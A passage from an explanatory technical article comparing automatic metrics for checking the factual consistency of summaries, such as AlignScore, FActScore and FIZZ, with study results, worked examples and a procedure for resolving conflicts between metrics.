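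*FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer example of a metric that does poorly on single summaries but ranks systems correctly. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each summarized 115 medical trial abstracts in plain language. Two senior medical students rated, from 1 to 4, how accurately the summaries described each trial's patients, treatment, comparison group, outcomes and results.

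The second column below shows how well each metric's scores for the 345 summaries correlated with the experts' average ratings. The other columns show the average score for each system. The metrics use different scales, so only the order within a row matters.

| Scored by | Rank correlation with experts | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4, after first extracting the key elements | 0.63 | 3.28 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
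| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 3.61 | 3.53 | 3.15 |
| QuestEval, a question-answering metric | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| QAFactEval | 0.41 | 3.68 | 1.98 | 1.89 |
| AlignScore | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| DAE, which checks grammatical links between words | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2 | 0.08 | 3.38 | 3.23 | 3.13 |

AlignScore ranked the three systems in the same order as the experts, despite a correlation of only 0.35. Llama-2 as a judge also produced the same order, although its scores for individual summaries were nearly unrelated to the experts' ratings.

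This ranking was easy to get right. A random order of three systems is correct one time in six, and Alpaca's summaries had over three times as much word overlap with the abstracts as the other systems' summaries did, so a metric that only rewarded copying would have put Alpaca first.

AlignScore's correlation with the experts' ratings is low partly because the experts gave the lowest rating to any element the summary left out, such as a comparison group, and AlignScore doesn't penalize omissions. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that comparing one overall score with ratings of particular elements is "not an equivalent comparison". AlignScore's correlation was highest for the trial's results, at 0.33, and lowest for the treatment, at 0.15.

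They also excluded explanations that the systems had added from this test, since checking them requires outside sources. Such additions are common in medical summaries for the public. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), experts compared 200 human-written summaries with their abstracts. By the paper's counts, about 29% of the 2,740 sentences were explanations with no matching sentence in the abstract, so a metric's results for them depend heavily on the text it checks them against.

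### Long documents and finer labels

The form of the human labels can also change which metric seems best. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, ran 11 checkers, including AlignScore, on four collections of summaries of long documents. A yes-or-no label treats a 15-sentence summary the same whether it has one error or 15 errors, so they also used a continuous label, the share of a summary's sentences or clauses that people found consistent.

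The checkers were ranked twice, by AUC-ROC on the yes-or-no labels and by correlation with the continuous labels. The two rankings were similar on two collections, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.99, but nearly unrelated on the other two, at −0.18 and −0.09.

In LongEval, a collection with many errors, the small checker InfUsE was the best at separating error-free summaries from the rest, with an AUC-ROC of 96.5 out of 100. However, it had the worst correlation (0.72) with the continuous labels, which reflect how much of a summary is wrong. Bespoke-7B had the best correlation (0.94) but a lower AUC-ROC (90.1). AlignScore had a correlation of 0.74 and an AUC-ROC of 91.2. Zhong and Litman recommend continuous labels for long summaries, unless nearly all the sentences are inconsistent.

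The tests also included FENICE, which splits summaries into claims as FActScore does. AlignScore had the higher AUC-ROC on two of the four collections and FENICE on the other two, by margins of 0.8 to 5.5 points. Splitting into claims gave no consistent advantage over checking whole sentences, although the two metrics also use different models.

Newer summarizers made the checkers' task harder. On UniSumEval, the largest of the four collections, correlations with the continuous labels depended heavily on which kind of model had written the summaries:

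| Summaries by | AlignScore | Bespoke-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, such as BART | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Open language models, such as Mistral 7B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Proprietary models, such as GPT-4-turbo | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For summaries by the proprietary models, only Gemini among the 11 checkers had a statistically significant correlation. The drop in correlation may be partly due to the summaries themselves. If nearly all of them are almost free of errors, their labels hardly vary, and even a good checker will have a low correlation. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current checkers may do better.

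False alarms are a large part of why the metrics disagree. People found errors in 392 of UniSumEval's 5,299 sentences. AlignScore flagged 904 sentences, but based on its published detection rates, only about 154 of those contained errors. The other 83% or so were false alarms. FineSurE, which prompts a language model to check each sentence, flagged 1,129 and caught about 285 of the errors. With this many false alarms, two checkers can flag largely different sentences even if they catch many of the same errors.

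Some of the apparent false alarms are mistakes in the labels. In another of the collections, Zhong and Litman looked at the 200 sentences on which the checkers most often contradicted the human label. At least nine of the ten checkers in this analysis contradicted the label on each sentence. People had marked 177 of the sentences as free of errors, but many of those were incomplete or ungrammatical and should have counted as errors.

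Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they share faults. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023), which introduced a metric unrelated to FActScore despite its name, compared older metrics on summaries of medical papers. Several correlated strongly with one another, but none correlated strongly with human judgements of factual consistency.

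## Methods that combine the two approaches, and how to settle a conflict

When AlignScore or FActScore is more accurate, comparing their total scores can't show which of their differences mattered. Swapping one component and keeping the rest the same gives a better idea.

### Changing the size of the unit

The year before both metrics appeared, Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, ran this kind of test on the SummaC benchmark. They used one entailment model throughout and varied how much of the source and the summary it received at a time:

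| Source text | Summary text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document, up to 500 tokens | Whole summary | 72.3% |
| Whole document, up to 500 tokens | One sentence | 76.4% |
| Best-matching sentences, joined together | One sentence | 76.1% |
| One sentence | One sentence | 75.1% |
| Best-matching sentences, joined together | Part of a sentence | 73.3% |
| One sentence | Part of a sentence | 71.4% |

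Splitting the summary into sentences helped, but splitting those sentences further lowered performance by about three points. The best combination compared one summary sentence with a long stretch of the source, which is close to the design AlignScore later used.

No unit of comparison was best on all six datasets. On one, comparing single sentences reached 89.9%, while using the whole document reached only 84.6%. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of unit. When Glover and colleagues subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, the sentence-to-sentence result fell from 75.1% to 69.0%.

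Their sentence parts came from a program that labels who did what to whom, which probably splits sentences more crudely than a modern language model. Later studies used language models and still found little benefit. *MiniCheck* comes closest to combining the two metrics directly, because it gave AlignScore's model atomic facts instead of whole claims and accepted a claim only if every fact passed. AlignScore's average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact rose from 70.4% to 71.5%. For seven other checkers, the change ranged from a 3.3-point loss to a 1.2-point gain. Claims usually contained two to four facts, so checking them took two to four times as much computation.

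*DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight loss from the same all-or-nothing rule and attributes it to minor facts that are hard to verify. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) found a similar pattern with 2026 models in *TriQua*, where they tested three ways of splitting claims on a cleaned collection of fact-checking examples. Their larger judge, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, had an F1 of 86.2 when it checked whole claims and between 81.1 and 85.9 when it checked the pieces. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, checking whole claims scored at least four points higher than checking the pieces. The splitting methods scored lower mostly because they rejected supported claims, since one rejected piece was enough to reject the whole claim.

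Small units worked better when Liu and colleagues measured how much of a text was correct instead of judging whether all of it was. Their method, TriQua, separates a claim's core from its qualifiers. It splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into one core statement and two qualifiers, so a wrong year removes a third of the credit. On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by about 0.08 on average. Counting each claim and its qualifiers as one unit raised the difference to between 0.09 and 0.10. This comparison favours small units because the human scores were also shares of atomic facts. Even so, splitting a text makes sense for measuring how much of it is right, but calls for more care when deciding whether all of it is.

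The evidence supplied with each part of a claim also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had a language model judge whether each rumour was true. Checking rumours whole gave an F1 of 0.56. Adding the parts, each with its correct label and the passages that people had matched to it, raised F1 to 0.63. With the same labels but all the evidence repeated after every part, F1 was 0.59, which wasn't a statistically significant gain over 0.56.

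That improvement depended on both the labels and the matched passages. With the passages alone, F1 dropped to 0.55. On a larger fact-checking collection with neither labels nor matched passages, splitting lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. These numbers don't carry over to FActScore, because rumours differ from summaries and FActScore judges each fact in a separate prompt. But the results suggest that finer units need correspondingly good evidence.

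### How FIZZ works

FIZZ, the metric that Yang and colleagues introduced, combines atomic facts like FActScore's with a search for the best-supporting passage like AlignScore's. It works in six steps:

1. Replace pronouns with names in both the source and the summary.
2. Have a language model split each summary sentence into atomic facts.
3. Discard any fact that doesn't follow from a sentence of the summary.
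4. Score each remaining fact against every source sentence with an entailment model, and keep the highest score.
5. If "entailment" isn't the model's most probable label for that best match, add neighbouring source sentences, up to three in a row, and keep the highest score found.
6. Give the summary the score of its worst fact.

Step 1 alone can change a verdict. In one example, the source passage used "he" for the footballer Chris Gunter, while the atomic fact used his name. Replacing the pronoun with the name raised the entailment score from 0.09 to 0.83. Step 3 catches facts that the splitter made up, such as "The mass is a noun", which came from a sentence about the size of a mass rising from the sea.

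Yang and colleagues removed steps one at a time and measured balanced accuracy on the AggreFact news summaries:

| Version | Longer summaries | One-sentence summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FIZZ | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.0% |
| Without wider passages | 72.2% | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| Without the filter | 64.7% | 70.0% | 67.4% |
| Without atomic facts | 63.6% | 65.8% | 64.7% |

Atomic facts added about six points here, whereas sub-sentence units lowered accuracy in Glover and colleagues' test. The filter may explain part of the difference, because unfiltered facts scored only about a point higher than no splitting on the longer summaries, which is within the margin of error. The average score also varied with the language model used for splitting, from 65.2% to 71.0% across five models. Orca-2 had the highest average and produced the shortest facts.

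FIZZ beat AlignScore by ten points on the longer summaries and matched it on the one-sentence ones. Its lead shrank when Yang and colleagues used all of AggreFact and chose a separate cut-off for each part. FIZZ then averaged 71.2%, AlignScore 70.1% and FActScore 69.0%. Whether AlignScore or FActScore is the better checker depends partly on which systems wrote the summaries. FActScore led 69.9% to 53.4% on longer summaries by the newest systems in the benchmark, but AlignScore led 80.2% to 73.9% on those by the oldest.

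### The lowest score or the average

FIZZ's last step makes it much stricter than a metric that averages. Take the six facts of the bridge summary, with invented entailment scores. In the second row "Leeds" has replaced "York", so everything is correct, but the model has misjudged one fact:

| Summary | Fact scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false fact | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.04, 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
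| No false facts, one misjudged | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.33, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both summaries pass on their average score and fail on their lowest score, so each rule misclassifies one of them. The 0.33 comes from a real case that Yang and colleagues describe. FIZZ could reject a correct summary because the fact "The tweet was about a rocket landing" got that score, although the sentence it came from scored well when checked whole.

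Longer summaries give the model more chances to make such a mistake. Suppose it wrongly marks down 3% of correct facts, independently of one another. A correct summary then fails 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, of the time if it has six facts, and about 46% of the time if it has 20. The lowest score is therefore better used to find a sentence to check than as a final judgment.

### LongDocFACTScore's search for passages

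Despite its name, *LongDocFACTScore* is much closer in structure to AlignScore than to FActScore. It uses a search step in place of AlignScore's fixed chunks, and it doesn't use FActScore's atomic facts or true-or-false judge.

For each summary sentence, LongDocFACTScore finds the three closest matches in the source by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It builds a three-sentence snippet around each match, as Mujahid and colleagues did when they tested AlignScore on long documents. It then scores the summary sentence with BARTScore, an older metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the sentence given the snippet.

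Searching makes the method fast. Scoring 15 summaries of medical papers took 8 seconds, compared with 134 when every source sentence was a candidate. Searching didn't reduce accuracy either. The rank correlation with expert judgements (Kendall's tau) was 0.61 with three snippets and 0.58 with all of them.

On two new sets of summaries of scientific papers, LongDocFACTScore had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' judgments, while BARTScore on a shortened source had 0.39 and 0.49. But the experts judged each sentence against only two snippets of the paper, which the researchers had selected by embedding similarity, much as the metric selects its own. If the search missed the relevant passage, both the experts and the metric would probably give the sentence a low score. On an older set, whose annotators considered the entire article, LongDocFACTScore's correlation was only 0.29, against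 0.22 for BARTScore and 0.26 for a ROUGE score. That smaller advantage is probably the better guide to how the method does on new documents.

### Training on two metrics that agree

Other researchers use several unchanged metrics at once. Ye and colleagues trained summarizers on pairs of nearly identical summaries that SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity ranked in the same order. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed. Training made the preferred summary in each remaining pair more probable.

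They measured the result with AlignScore, which they hadn't used in training. The full procedure raised BART's score on BBC articles from 61.9 to 86.6. The score reached only 71.4 with sentence similarity alone, 79.7 with SummaC alone, and 78.5 with both metrics but no filter for contradictory choices. On Reddit posts, however, the filter slightly lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J, another older model. For the two newer models, versions of LLaMA and DeepSeek, the full procedure added 0.7 to 2.6 points.

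FactCC, an older error detector that also had no role in the training, gave summaries higher scores after training in all eight combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini found more summaries free of errors after training, although it usually preferred the ones written before. No people rated the summaries.

### Choosing among candidate summaries

Metrics can also improve a system's output without any training. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, had a model write 16 candidate summaries of each article and then picked one. They scored each candidate twice. Its consistency score came from FIZZ or from FENICE, which also checks extracted facts. Its consensus score measured how well it agreed with 64 other summaries by the same model, on the theory that a made-up detail seldom turns up in most of them. After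 putting both scores on a common scale, they computed

final score = w × consensus + (1 − w) × consistency

with w = 0.75, so consensus counted three times as much.

When candidate summaries were generated in one way, choosing among them by FENICE and consensus together raised the average FIZZ score from 39.4 to 52.4 on longer news summaries and from 16.9 to 27.8 on one-sentence ones. Choosing by FENICE alone gave slightly higher scores, 55.8 and 28.8. Consensus helped more on scores that compare a summary with a human-written one.

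Soetedjo and colleagues also asked people. Three crowdworkers rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 5:

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by FENICE and consensus | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 |
| Chosen by FIZZ and consensus | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 |
| Chosen by consensus alone | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| The model's ordinary output | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| Written by a person | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 |

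The best method gained 0.08 in factuality over the ordinary output, and the other two scored slightly below it. With only 50 articles and ratings this close to the maximum, these differences could easily be due to chance. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where annotators in Subbiah and colleagues' study had accepted nearly all the faulty summaries. The reported agreement of 0.70 is also inflated, because it uses only the two annotators who agreed most on each article.

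The automatic scores don't settle the matter, because they can conflict with human ratings. People rated BART summaries chosen from candidates that were generated by a different method. With that method, using FENICE and consensus to choose summaries lowered the FIZZ score, averaged over three models, from 68.4 to 65.9, but people rated the chosen summaries slightly more factual.

### Reporting the metric that made the choice

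Soetedjo and colleagues left a metric's scores out of their results wherever that metric had chosen the summaries, because picking the highest score favors summaries that the metric overrates by chance. Suppose all 16 candidates are equally faithful and should score 0.60, but the metric's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the 16 scores would average about 0.78. A paper that reported this number would show a gain of 0.18 even though the summaries had not improved.

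Training a model on either metric carries the same risk in a stronger form, because the model can learn to produce whatever the metric overrates. A model trained on AlignScore might write sentences without content or short, safe statements, while one trained on FActScore might produce the repeated and obvious facts that Core removes.

Reporting a different metric helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. FIZZ is a weak check on a system that used FENICE, because both rely on extracted facts and entailment models. AlignScore is a somewhat better check on Ye and colleagues' training, but it still resembles SummaC, one of the two metrics they trained on, because both judge entailment and average over sentences. Neither metric can replace having people compare a sample of summaries with their sources.

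A measure of coverage would also show whether a system had gained precision by leaving facts out. *FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) combines coverage with consistency for summaries of product reviews. It matches each fact in the summary to its closest fact in the reviews to measure consistency, does the reverse to measure coverage, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. A summary with a consistency of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.4 gets 0.55. Because the method measures similarity in meaning rather than support, it is better suited to spotting omissions than to replacing an entailment check.

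### Settling a conflict

When AlignScore and FActScore disagree about a summary, a third metric adds another vote but doesn't explain the first two. The following procedure uses what they already compute:

1. Confirm that both metrics used the same grounding text. If FActScore used Wikipedia, run it again with the source document, and check that the judge's prompt actually contains passages from it. Turn off the penalty for short texts.
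2. List AlignScore's lowest-scoring sentences and FActScore's unsupported facts, and put each fact beside the sentence it came from. One error can produce several rejected facts. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) handles this in its version of FActScore by having the judge describe each inconsistency and then merging descriptions of the same one.
3. Read the listed sentences and facts against the source. Search the whole document and not only the retrieved passages, because the evidence may be somewhere neither metric looked. Then read the summary from start to finish for a misleading order of events or a missing condition, which both metrics can overlook.
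4. Sort each item by cause. The summary may contradict the source or add something to it. The splitter may have dropped a qualification or invented a fact, the search may have missed the evidence, or the model may have misjudged it. If none of these applies, the formulas probably account for the difference.
5. Correct the summary if it is wrong. If a metric is wrong, record the cause and leave its score as it is, since adjusting scores by hand would make them impossible to compare with others.
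6. Report both scores, with the number of facts and the name of the judge model.

It also helps to name the splitter in the report, since it is often a different model from the judge. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training summarizers, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to split text into claims and GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.0 Flash to check them. Its splitting prompt calls for claims that make sense alone, with pronouns replaced by names, which should prevent some of the conflicts found in step 4.

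Nobody can check thousands of summaries by hand, but a sample is manageable. It should include some summaries that both metrics accepted and some that both rejected, because reading only those on which they disagree would miss the mistakes they share. The human labels from this sample can then be used to calibrate the cut-offs.

For the bridge summary, step 2 produces one sentence with an AlignScore of 0.08 and one unsupported fact, that Harlow Ltd is based in York. Both results point to the word "York", where the source has "Leeds". The report could read: "The summary has an AlignScore of 0.52 (two sentences, lowest 0.08) and a FActScore of 0.83 without length penalty (five of six facts supported by the source article). It contradicts the source once, on the contractor's city." The names of the splitter and judge would follow the FActScore.
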